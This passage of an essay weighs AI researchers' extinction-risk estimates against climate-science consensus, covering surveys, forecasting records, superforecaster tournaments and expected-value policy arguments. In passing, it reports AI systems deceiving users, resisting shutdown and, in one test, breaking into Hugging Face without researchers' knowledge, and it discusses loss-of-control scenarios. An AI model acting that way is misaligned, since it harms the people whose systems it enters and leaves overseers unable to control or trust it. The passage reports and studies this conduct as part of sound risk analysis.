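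The 2012 survey gives the clearest contrast between views on the cause of warming and forecasts of its effects, because both questions went to the same group. Verheggen, Strengers and colleagues, in *Scientists’ Views about Attribution of Global Warming*, found 90 percent agreement on the cause among roughly the half of respondents who had published most on climate. Respondents later had to estimate sea level rise by 2100, giving a range they thought had a 66 percent chance of containing the true figure.

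In PBL's survey of climate scientists, only about 60 percent of those still taking part gave a sea-level range, and PBL says some of them probably answered in metres, although the form asked for centimetres. AI Impacts gets an answer from almost everyone who sees a question. The sea-level question was harder, because it asked for a range rather than a single percentage, and it came late in a long questionnaire. But many climate scientists may also have preferred to leave the forecast to specialists. If AI researchers had been as reluctant, their median estimate would come from a smaller and probably more confident group.

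The Dutch questionnaire also offered "Unknown due to lack of knowledge" and "I do not know" as separate answers to a question about past sea-level rise. The first option describes the state of the science, and the second the respondent's own knowledge. Offering both on the AI extinction question would help separate researchers who think nobody can know from those who haven't thought about it.

Experts' confidence in forecasts can be puzzling in climate science too. In surveys by Dennis Bray and Hans von Storch, climate scientists had fairly little confidence in how models handle clouds, but considerably more in the same models' ability to simulate average temperatures over the next 10 and 50 years. A model can get an average roughly right while handling one process badly, so the two answers don't contradict each other. But clouds strongly influence temperature, so it is reasonable to ask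 why the scientists had more confidence in the temperature simulations.

None of these surveys included the exact counterpart to the AI question, which would be how likely warming is to cause human extinction or something similarly permanent and severe. Climate scientists' answers to such a question might well vary as widely as those of the AI researchers.

### What a count of AI papers would find

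The other way to compare the two fields on the same terms is to count AI papers the way Cook's team counted climate papers. The claims of expert agreement on AI traced in earlier sections rest on surveys, signed statements or individual opinions rather than a literature count. A high percentage from such a count would mean little.

Raters of AI papers would first have to decide which statement to count. "AI could cause human extinction" is so weak that a paper that put the chance at one in a million would count as endorsing it. "The risk is at least 5 percent" is closer to what people quote, but few papers would contain a number. The climate raters had a simpler task because they were looking for views on the cause of a measured rise in temperature.

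Implied endorsements would cause even more trouble. Under a rule like the one that let the climate raters include papers on soil carbon storage, raters might count every paper on "alignment", meaning work on making AI systems do what people want, as an endorsement. But companies have a commercial reason to make chatbots follow instructions, and a paper on how to do it implies nothing about extinction. The number of researchers counted as worried could be large or very small, depending on how the raters treated such papers.

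Suppose the raters searched all the papers at the main machine learning venues and accepted only explicit statements. Most of the papers would take no position, because they cover topics such as training methods, datasets and particular applications. If, hypothetically, 45 of 10,000 papers called extinction a serious risk and five rejected the idea, endorsement would be 90 percent among the papers that took a position, but those papers would make up only half a percent of the literature. In the 2013 climate count, about a third of the abstracts took a position.

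The main defence of leaving out climate papers that take no position is that scientists rarely restate what their whole field accepts. This defence fails for AI because the surveys show that machine learning researchers disagree about extinction risk. A paper on image recognition that doesn't mention the risk is therefore not evidence that its authors accept or reject it.

Cook's team checked the papers with no stated position by writing to their authors. The equivalent for AI would be to e-mail people who had published at the main venues, most of them on other subjects, and ask what they think about extinction. AI Impacts has been doing almost exactly this since 2016. The surveys are therefore a better source than a literature count would be, even with their low response rates.

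Raters could instead look at position papers, which argue for a point of view rather than report a new method. Two of the leading conferences, NeurIPS and ICML, have tracks for them. *An Investigation of the NeurIPS and ICML 2025 Position Tracks* (2026) cites an ICML position paper by Jan Kulveit and colleagues titled "Humanity faces existential risk from gradual disempowerment", which raters could easily classify. Other position papers on the same reference list are about peer review, algebra in deep learning and benchmarks for graph learning, so many papers in these tracks would still not address extinction.

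The people who write about the danger have also chosen to do so. A researcher who thinks that AI may end humanity has a strong reason to write a paper about it. One who finds the idea far-fetched will usually write about something else. The formula for uneven replies can show how much this matters, with k now standing for how much more likely worried researchers are to write on the subject. If the field were split exactly in half and k were 32, the count would be

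32 / (32 + 1) = 97 percent.

It is hard to believe that researchers who hold one view would be 32 times as likely as those who hold the other to reply to an e-mail, but quite possible that they would be 32 times as likely to write a paper. A literature count could therefore report 97 percent agreement in a field that is evenly divided.

Self-selection also affects climate papers, but less severely. Most of the abstracts that endorsed human-caused warming were not written to argue for it, and a scientist with good evidence for another cause would have had a strong incentive to publish it. Such evidence would appear in papers on measurements, models and the physics of the climate, and in the later count by Lynas and colleagues, 98 percent of those papers endorsed human-caused warming.

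Very few papers would qualify for an AI count limited to decisive evidence. An experiment can show that a particular system deceived its users or resisted being switched off, and this bears on some steps in the argument for extinction risk. But it can't establish how likely people are to lose control of systems that nobody has built yet, or whether losing control would be fatal. Papers arguing that the risk is small can't settle these questions either. A count of papers would therefore mostly record which arguments researchers had chosen to publish.

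### How far the analogy goes

People who cite the two figures together still have a serious case. Most people can't evaluate climate models or the behaviour of neural networks, so it is sensible to ask what researchers in both fields think. Surveys in both fields have also shown that common impressions of researchers' views were wrong.

Governments also began to act on climate change without 97 percent agreement. Countries adopted the United Nations climate convention in 1992, a year after the Gallup poll that found 67 percent agreement among scientists working on global warming. If governments could reasonably act on that level of agreement, it seems odd to demand near-unanimity about AI, especially when the possible harm is greater.

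One argument against the analogy is that expert agreement is persuasive when it results from evidence. Two signs suggest that this is true of climate science: agreement has grown over the decades, and Verheggen and colleagues found that it increases with expertise. Among AI researchers, estimates vary little with experience or citation count. Grace and colleagues conclude from the wide spread of answers that there is no strong evidence, understood by all experts, that an extremely bad outcome is either certain or implausible. On their reading, the AI figures reflect a lack of knowledge, unlike the 97 percent figure, which reflects what climate scientists have learned.

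Placing the numbers together therefore makes the AI estimate seem more authoritative than it is. It can also backfire, because a reader who has heard that "experts agree" and then learns that about half of the respondents put the risk below 10 percent may dismiss the subject, even though a 5 percent risk would be alarming.

The objection defeats any claim that AI researchers have reached a consensus like that of climate scientists. It does not weaken the argument for precaution, which depends on how bad the outcome would be and on whether a substantial number of informed people take it seriously. A better climate parallel would compare forecasts. In one survey, 77 percent of the IPCC authors who responded expect at least 2.5 degrees of warming, and in another, 51 percent of the machine learning authors who responded see at least a 10 percent chance that AI will cause extinction or a similarly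 permanent loss of human power.

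## How much weight researchers' estimates deserve

In the latest AI Impacts survey, about half of 1,489 machine learning researchers put the chance of extinction or disempowerment at 10 percent or more. A reader who can't assess the danger directly might want to adopt the researchers' estimate, or at least move towards it. The argument for doing so has three premises, which people who quote the figure rarely state:

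1. Machine learning researchers are experts on whether AI will cause a catastrophe.
2. They formed their judgements at least partly independently of one another.
3. They drew on relevant evidence.

If all three are true, the combined estimate is probably better than an outsider's guess, and outsiders should give it a lot of weight. If they are only partly true, outsiders should still move their own estimates towards it, but less far.

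### Choosing whom to trust

In *Experts: Which Ones Should You Trust?* (2001), the philosopher Alvin Goldman asks how a layperson can choose between experts who disagree. He discusses five kinds of evidence: the experts' arguments, their credentials, their interests and biases, their past records, and the number of other experts on each side.

Most of this evidence helps little in judging estimates of extinction risk. Publishing at a leading conference shows that other researchers valued someone's work on machine learning, but the reviewers did not test whether the author can predict how governments will react to a dangerous system. Counting how many researchers agree doesn't settle the question, because about half put the risk above 10 percent and about half put it below. Researchers' interests could bias them either way, since a company's staff may gain if the public thinks AI is safe,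 but also if investors think it is immensely powerful. Laypeople often can't follow the technical arguments, although Goldman suggests that they can sometimes see which side answers objections better. The remaining evidence is the experts' past record, which he considered perhaps the best evidence available to a layperson.

The philosopher Boaz Miller asked in *When Is Consensus Knowledge Based?* (2013) when agreement among experts is a sign of knowledge rather than of shared bias or pressure to conform. According to Miller, knowledge is the better explanation when several different lines of evidence seem to support the conclusion, the experts who agree come from varied backgrounds, and they share standards of evidence and mean the same things by their terms.

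The consensus on human-caused warming fits Miller's conditions well, because temperature records, the physics of greenhouse gases and studies of past climates all support it. AI researchers have no consensus on extinction, so the conditions don't apply to them. Even if tomorrow they all gave a 10 percent chance of extinction, no comparable lines of evidence would support that number, and nearly all the researchers would belong to one profession.

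### How much independence matters

Goldman illustrates the need for independence with a guru whose followers believe whatever he believes. Their agreement adds no evidence beyond his own opinion, however many followers he has.

A weaker form of the problem affects any group whose members share sources of error. Suppose all researchers' estimates have errors of the same typical size, and let ρ be the correlation between any two researchers' errors, which is 0 if the errors are unrelated and 1 if they are identical. The average of n such estimates is then only as accurate as the average of

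n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

fully independent ones. For 1,489 researchers and a correlation of 0.1, that is about 10 independent estimates. For a correlation of 0.5, it is about two. However many people take part, the result can never exceed 1/ρ. Nobody can measure ρ for extinction risk without knowing the right answer, but machine learning researchers attend the same conferences and read many of the same papers. Even a fairly weak shared bias would make a survey of thousands about as informative as a small committee.

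Language models are an extreme case. The 241 models in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* came from 33 developers, but their answers had a median of 10 percent and a standard deviation of only 4.6 percentage points, compared with 23 among the researchers. Counting the models as 241 experts would suggest a near-consensus.

But the models probably echo their training data, as the study's author, Julian Kauk, warns. Eighteen percent of their explanations referred to surveys, experts, forecasters or similar sources. Estimates from newer models also vary less, with a standard deviation of 3.4 points for models released since March 2026, compared with 5.5 points for earlier ones. Longer reasoning barely changed the models' best estimates, as one would expect if they were mostly repeating a familiar number.

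One of Kauk's findings is harder to explain by copying. The typical estimate rose from 7 percent among the cheapest models to 13.2 percent among the most expensive. More expensive models tend to be more capable, though Kauk notes that price is an imperfect measure of capability. More capable models may understand the danger better, but they may also have absorbed more of what worried people have written.

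The researchers' answers range from 0 to 100 percent, but such wide disagreement doesn't prove that they formed their views independently. Worried researchers may have taken their views from one set of writers and unworried researchers from another, in which case the survey's thousands of answers would reflect only a few separate lines of thought.

### What the forecasting record shows

AI Impacts has surveyed researchers for long enough that some of their early predictions can now be checked. In the 2016 survey, the median date for a task was the year by which the combined forecast gave AI a 50 percent chance of being able to do it. The table compares four of these dates with what happened.

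| Task | Median date | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Play poker well enough to win the World Series of Poker | about 2020 | The program Pluribus beat leading professionals in 2019 |
| Fold laundry as well and as fast as a clothing shop employee | about 2022 | No robot could do this by then |
| Write a high-school history essay that would get a high grade | 2026 | Chatbots could do this by 2023 |
| Match the best entrants in the Putnam, a mathematics contest for undergraduates | about 2050 | DeepSeek reported in 2025 that its model had outscored the best entrant on the 2024 problems |

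Four tasks are too few to estimate an error rate, and an event given a 50 percent chance of happening by a certain date may well come earlier or later. Still, the researchers expected the laundry robot too soon and success in the mathematics contest about 25 years too late, even though mathematics is much closer to their own work than housework is.

Other forecasters have also underestimated AI's progress in mathematics. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute asked experts and superforecasters how soon AI would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. The superforecasters, who had a record of unusually accurate predictions in forecasting tournaments, gave it a 2.3 percent chance by 2025, and the experts gave it 8.6 percent. Systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached that standard in July 2025. The institute found that both groups had also underestimated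 progress on several standard tests of AI ability.

Unbiased forecasters should revise their predictions in both directions, because anyone who knows which way a forecast will move next should move it now. Forecasts about AI have moved mostly one way. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* notes that AI Impacts' median date for high-level machine intelligence moved 13 years earlier between the 2022 and 2023 surveys. The review, published by the American research organisation RAND and drafted mostly by language models, also finds that the field lacks resolved forecasts for judging its methods.

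The Forecasting Research Institute has seen a similar change in its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, which surveys the same people repeatedly. According to *Experts and superforecasters update their AI timelines* (2026), the share of experts who thought AI would most likely be "the technology of the century" rose from 38 to 53 percent between the first and eighth rounds. Among superforecasters, the most popular answer rose from "technology of the decade" to "technology of the century". The forecasters now consider their old forecasts too low, though this doesn't prove that those forecasts were wrong.

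### Why a record on progress may not carry over

A disaster through loss of control requires at least three things: someone builds very capable AI, people lose control of it, and they fail to recover before the damage is permanent. The forecasts that can be checked so far concern only the first.

Suppose two researchers both see a 90 percent chance that very capable AI will exist. One puts the chance of losing control at 30 percent and the chance of failing to recover at 40 percent. The other puts them at 2 and 5 percent. Their estimates of a permanent catastrophe are

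0.9 × 0.3 × 0.4 = 10.8 percent

and

0.9 × 0.02 × 0.05 = 0.09 percent.

The first estimate is 120 times the second, even though the two researchers could have identical records of predicting AI progress. Evidence that experts underestimate progress is a reason to expect capable AI sooner, but it doesn't show that they underestimate the danger, because capable systems might also be easier to control than they expected.

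AI forecasters raise the same issue. In November 2026, Alexander reported in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that specialised AI systems now equal or beat the best human forecasters on ordinary questions, such as who will win an election. Extinction is among the least familiar kinds of question, and Alexander writes that researchers still need to learn how the systems' skill declines as questions become less familiar.

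Harford (2026), in *The problem with P(doom)*, describes how the psychologist Philip Tetlock made predictions testable by tying each one to an objective measure and a deadline. If extinction happened, nobody would be left to score the forecasts. If it didn't, humanity's survival would barely help distinguish a forecaster who had said 1 percent from one who had said 10. Harford notes that Geoffrey Hinton called a 10 percent risk "not unreasonable" in a BBC interview, but added that nobody really knows how to make a sensible estimate.

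### Experts against superforecasters

The Forecasting Research Institute tried to get better estimates by having experts and superforecasters argue with each other in its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. The tournament ran from June to October 2022 with 80 superforecasters and 89 experts, according to an account that Rose Hadshar wrote with the institute. Participants worked through four stages, with incentives for accurate predictions and persuasive explanations.

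Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament* explains the hope that the experts' knowledge and the superforecasters' skill would lead them to similar answers, but their answers differed. The estimates for extinction caused by AI by 2100 come from *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, a 2024 essay by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor in their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology.

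| Group | Lower quartile | Median | Upper quartile |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI experts | 0.25% | 3% | 12% |
| Superforecasters | close to 0 | 0.38% | 1% |

The experts' median estimate of extinction risk was about eight times the superforecasters'. The experts also disagreed widely among themselves, and their upper-quartile estimate was 48 times their lower-quartile one. Narayanan and Kapoor quote the tournament's report as saying that few people changed their minds, even among the most active participants.

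The Forecasting Research Institute then brought together 22 people who disagreed especially strongly, and reported the outcome in *Results from an Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk*. The worried group, all experts, put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 at 20 percent, while the sceptics, mostly superforecasters, put it at 0.12 percent. The participants looked for events before 2030 that would change their minds, but neither group moved far towards the other.

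If they had to choose, Narayanan and Kapoor would trust the superforecasters, because forecasters trained to combine information and avoid bias have outperformed subject experts in past research. But that research mostly concerned politics and world events over short periods, and the superforecasters were worse than the experts at predicting AI's performance on the Mathematical Olympiad. Neither group has a record on questions that take 80 years to resolve. The choice between 3 and 0.38 percent depends on whether general forecasting skill or knowledge of AI matters more, which past results don't settle.

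### The 2026 panel

In May and June 2026, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel estimated the chance of a less extreme event, an AI catastrophe that kills more than 10 percent of the world's population within five years. The overall medians in the table come from Insider.gr, and the medians for slow and rapid AI progress up to 2030 come from the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*.

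| Catastrophe by | Experts, overall | Experts, if progress is slow | Experts, if progress is rapid | Superforecasters, overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 0.3% | 0.08% | 1% | 0.1% |
| 2050 | 2% | 1% | 5% | 0.88% |
| 2100 | 5% | 2% | 10% | 2.4% |

In the slow scenario, AI is only a capable assistant to human workers, while in the rapid one it matches or surpasses the best people at mental and physical tasks. The experts' estimate for 2100 is five times as high in the rapid scenario, so a single figure for "the risk from AI" rests on an unstated assumption about the pace of progress. The panel also answered before OpenAI revealed in July that its models had broken into the AI company Hugging Face during a test, without the knowledge of the researchers running it.

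The panel's 5 percent for 2100 is lower than the 10 percent median in the latest AI Impacts survey, but the two don't necessarily conflict. The AI Impacts figure mostly comes from questions with no deadline, and it includes a permanent loss of human power, which might kill few people. Human extinction within a five-year period would count as a catastrophe of the size the panel considered, so its typical expert can't consistently give it more than a 5 percent chance by 2100.

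Smaller disasters offer a way to test at least some of these views. The panel estimated the chance that AI will cause at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage in a single event by the end of 2050. The median was 62 percent among experts, 70 percent among superforecasters and 35 percent among the general public. The superforecasters were more worried than the experts about a limited disaster, though less worried about an enormous one. The two groups apparently disagree about how likely a disaster is to grow, and some forecasters expected early disasters to prompt protective measures.

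Such events could happen soon enough for forecasts of them to be scored. Both groups think that if one does happen, there is an even chance it will come by 2035. Tetlock is also involved in the Automatic AI Risks Outlook, a project that applies this idea to AI forecasters. Harford reports that it covers disasters ranging from the loss of a thousand lives to the loss of 10 percent of humanity. The AI forecasters put the chance of the largest disaster at less than 0.5 percent by 2030 and less than 5 percent by 2050. These figures are compatible with the panel's but may not be independent of them, because AI forecasters may have learned from published human forecasts.

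### The case that the numbers have no sound basis

Narayanan and Kapoor argue that governments should not base policy on any of these estimates. They see three ways to justify a probability to someone who doubts it, and argue that none works for extinction by AI.

One way to estimate a risk is to count similar past events, but extinction by AI has none. Forecasters have used animal extinctions and the industrial revolution as comparisons, but neither shows how likely people are to build superintelligent AI or lose control of it. Smaller disasters don't solve the problem either. In *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain*, titotal explains that an analyst can extrapolate from small terrorist attacks to larger ones, but that AI has caused too few deaths to show a trend. Even a good trend would describe today's systems rather than the ones people fear.

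A forecaster could instead calculate the probability from a theory, as astronomers do for asteroids. They have observed thousands of small impacts, know how the frequency of impacts varies with size, and can estimate how large an impact would have to be to ruin harvests worldwide. No comparable theory exists for how technology and governments will develop.

The remaining option is personal judgement, which a forecaster can defend by pointing to a good record. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that an ordinary record is almost no evidence of skill at forecasting very unlikely events. They imagine a perfect forecaster and a rival who is just as good except that he never gives a probability below 1 percent. If the two answer different sets of questions covering all probabilities evenly, it would take on the order of a hundred million forecasts to show that the rival is worse, even with the more sensitive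 of two common scoring rules.

That number depends heavily on the setup. If both forecasters answered the same 1,000 questions about events with true probabilities spread evenly between 0 and 1 percent, the rival's forecasts would imply 10 events, but on average only five would happen. A thousand questions would usually be enough to raise strong suspicions, so researchers can detect a habit of exaggerating small risks if they ask enough questions about rare events. But they would have to ask about risks such as local floods or bank failures, and someone who predicts those well may still be bad at predicting extinction.

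Shared biases can persist when there is no evidence to correct them. Narayanan and Kapoor suspect that the estimates are too high, partly because people who believe AI will change the world are more likely to become AI researchers. They add that later forecasters may start from published medians, which would bring the estimates closer together without making them more accurate. They leave out reasons why forecasters might underestimate the risk because, they argue, the burden of proof is on people who want to restrict others' freedom. That rule is defensible for policy, but the omission means their essay doesn't show whether the estimates are too high on balance.

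They republished the essay in AI as Normal Technology in September 2026, under the title *AI existential risk probabilities are (still) too unreliable to inform policy*. In a new introduction, they write that current estimates are no more rigorous than those of 2024. They do not accuse forecasters of trying to mislead anyone. They support forecasting in general, and Narayanan advises the Forecasting Research Institute's expert panel.

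In *No, AI bots won't extinguish humanity on their own* (Los Angeles Times, 2026), Michael Vermeer, who studies the security risks of new technologies at RAND, writes that extinction forecasts are "better understood as prophecies" because they depend on assumptions nobody can test. He and his colleagues had examined how AI might cause extinction through nuclear weapons, engineered diseases or deliberate changes to the climate. They concluded that extinction by any of these means would require human action and that anyone attempting it would face major obstacles, but that it "cannot be ruled out".

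### What a guess is worth

In AI Impacts' FAQ, Grace accepts much of this criticism. She writes that experts' predictions are inconsistent and that their answers vary so much that the average respondent must be fairly inaccurate. The results are best treated as rough estimates. She thinks they are often a better reason for urgent, more careful study than for acting on the exact figures.

Her defence is that governments have to guess whether the benefits of letting companies develop AI quickly outweigh the dangers, both when they allow it and when they restrict it. Without a reliable model, she would rather consult many fairly well-informed people than leave the guess to whichever official has to decide.

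She also argues that the surveys refute the idea that nobody in AI is worried about extinction, and this holds even if the researchers' guesses are poor. It is less certain that those guesses are better than an official's. Researchers know more about how AI systems fail, but an official may know more about how governments respond to emergencies. It therefore makes sense for an official to ask researchers about what they have studied, such as how reliably people can control current systems, and other specialists about the rest.

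*A case for nuanced risk assessment*, a reply to Narayanan and Kapoor by a product manager at the forecasting site Metaculus, defends explicit probabilities because they make forecasters accountable. This is a good argument for asking about AI progress, where forecasts can be checked within a few years. For extinction, the main benefit of a number is clarity, since "I think the risk is 5 percent" is easier to question than "I think the risk is serious".

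Even clear numbers don't always lead to clear communication. Lina Khan, then head of the US Federal Trade Commission, called herself an optimist about technology because she put the risk at only 15 percent. Narayanan and Kapoor report that her remark bewildered experts, and they think it shows how vague fears become precise-looking numbers and then vague impressions again.

### Whether a few percent is enough to act

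People who want action on AI often argue that they don't need a consensus, because if the possible loss is large enough, even a small chance of preventing it may be worth a lot.

Suppose a government could spend $100 billion on measures that would reduce the risk of extinction by one hundredth of its current level, for example from 5 to 4.95 percent. With eight billion people alive, the expected number of lives saved is

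0.05 × 0.01 × 8 billion = 4 million,

at a cost of $25,000 per life. The next table repeats the calculation for other estimates of the risk.

| Risk of extinction | Expected lives saved | Cost per life |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 8 million | $12,500 |
| 5% | 4 million | $25,000 |
| 0.38% | 304,000 | about $330,000 |
| 1 in 8,000 | 10,000 | $10 million |
| 1 in a million | 80 | $1.25 billion |

If the government would pay up to $10 million to save a life, the programme is worthwhile at any risk above 1 in 8,000. The typical superforecaster in the 2022 tournament and the typical AI researcher both put the risk above that threshold, although their estimates differ by a factor of more than ten. The case for the programme therefore requires much less agreement than the claim that the risk is 5 or 10 percent.

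Insider.gr cites Molly Kinder, who studies AI and the labour market, making the related point that societies regularly go to great lengths to avoid dangers far less likely and less harmful than the catastrophe in the 2026 panel's question. Superforecasters gave that catastrophe a 1-in-1,000 chance of happening by 2030.

Uncertainty about whether the true risk is near the top or the bottom of the table should be taken seriously, because people in the experiment who answered in odds after reading about rare events gave estimates almost a million times lower. But uncertainty alone doesn't refute the argument. Someone who thinks the risk is equally likely to be 5 percent or 1 in a million should act as if it were about 2.5 percent, because the average depends almost entirely on the larger number.

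The same reasoning can justify almost anything. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine announcing, without evidence, an 80 percent chance that aliens will land within ten years. If the aliens were supposed to be deadly, a reader who thought there was even a 1-in-1,000 chance that the announcement was well founded would face a risk of 1 in 1,250, which is higher than 1 in 8,000. They compare such arguments to Pascal's wager, which holds that even a tiny chance of God's existence justifies belief because the reward is infinite. The comparison is strongest when people count all the future generations that extinction would prevent, because the possible loss is then so large that even the smallest probability would matter.

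The expected-loss argument therefore needs an independent reason to take the danger seriously before anyone multiplies its probability by the size of the loss. There is more reason to take the danger from AI seriously than the danger from the aliens, because companies are trying to build the systems in question and existing AI systems have already acted outside their developers' control. This evidence makes the danger plausible but doesn't show whether its probability is 5 percent or 0.1 percent.

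The assumption that the programme works is at least as important as the size of the risk. If the measures were as likely to raise the risk by one hundredth as to lower it by that amount, the expected number of lives saved would be zero in every row of the table. More generally, according to RAND's review of forecasting, knowing that an event has a 20 percent chance of happening does little to help an official judge whether a given policy would change that chance. Narayanan and Kapoor believe restricting AI development would probably increase the risk. One of their readers replied that if forecasts about AI are so unreliable, they can't be confident about that either.

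Acting on the risk can also lead to deaths. If a policy delayed AI by four years, and AI would have prevented a million deaths a year through better medicine, the delay would cancel the entire gain in the 5 percent row. *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (Kapoor and Narayanan, 2026) also describes political harms. Restricting what companies may release places a burden on people who have done no harm and can take useful tools away from the public. Emergency powers may also bypass democratic control.

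Kapoor and Narayanan use nuclear weapons to show how much effort it can take to restrict a technology. Preventing the weapons' spread has required inspections, decades of diplomacy and sometimes military force, even though bomb-makers need enriched uranium, which is hard to obtain. AI has no equivalent bottleneck, so Kapoor and Narayanan expect restrictions on it to be burdensome and only partly effective. They would rather make society more resilient to misuse. They are more open to modest steps, such as testing models before release, which could give defenders time to prepare.

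The case for acting without consensus is therefore strongest for measures that cost little and are unlikely to do harm. According to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, defence planners already prepare for attacks that are plausible and would be very damaging, without first agreeing on how likely they are. Narayanan and Kapoor favour policies that would help even if the risk from AI were negligible. The reader who questioned their confidence accepted that test but added that the policies should also help if the risk is high.
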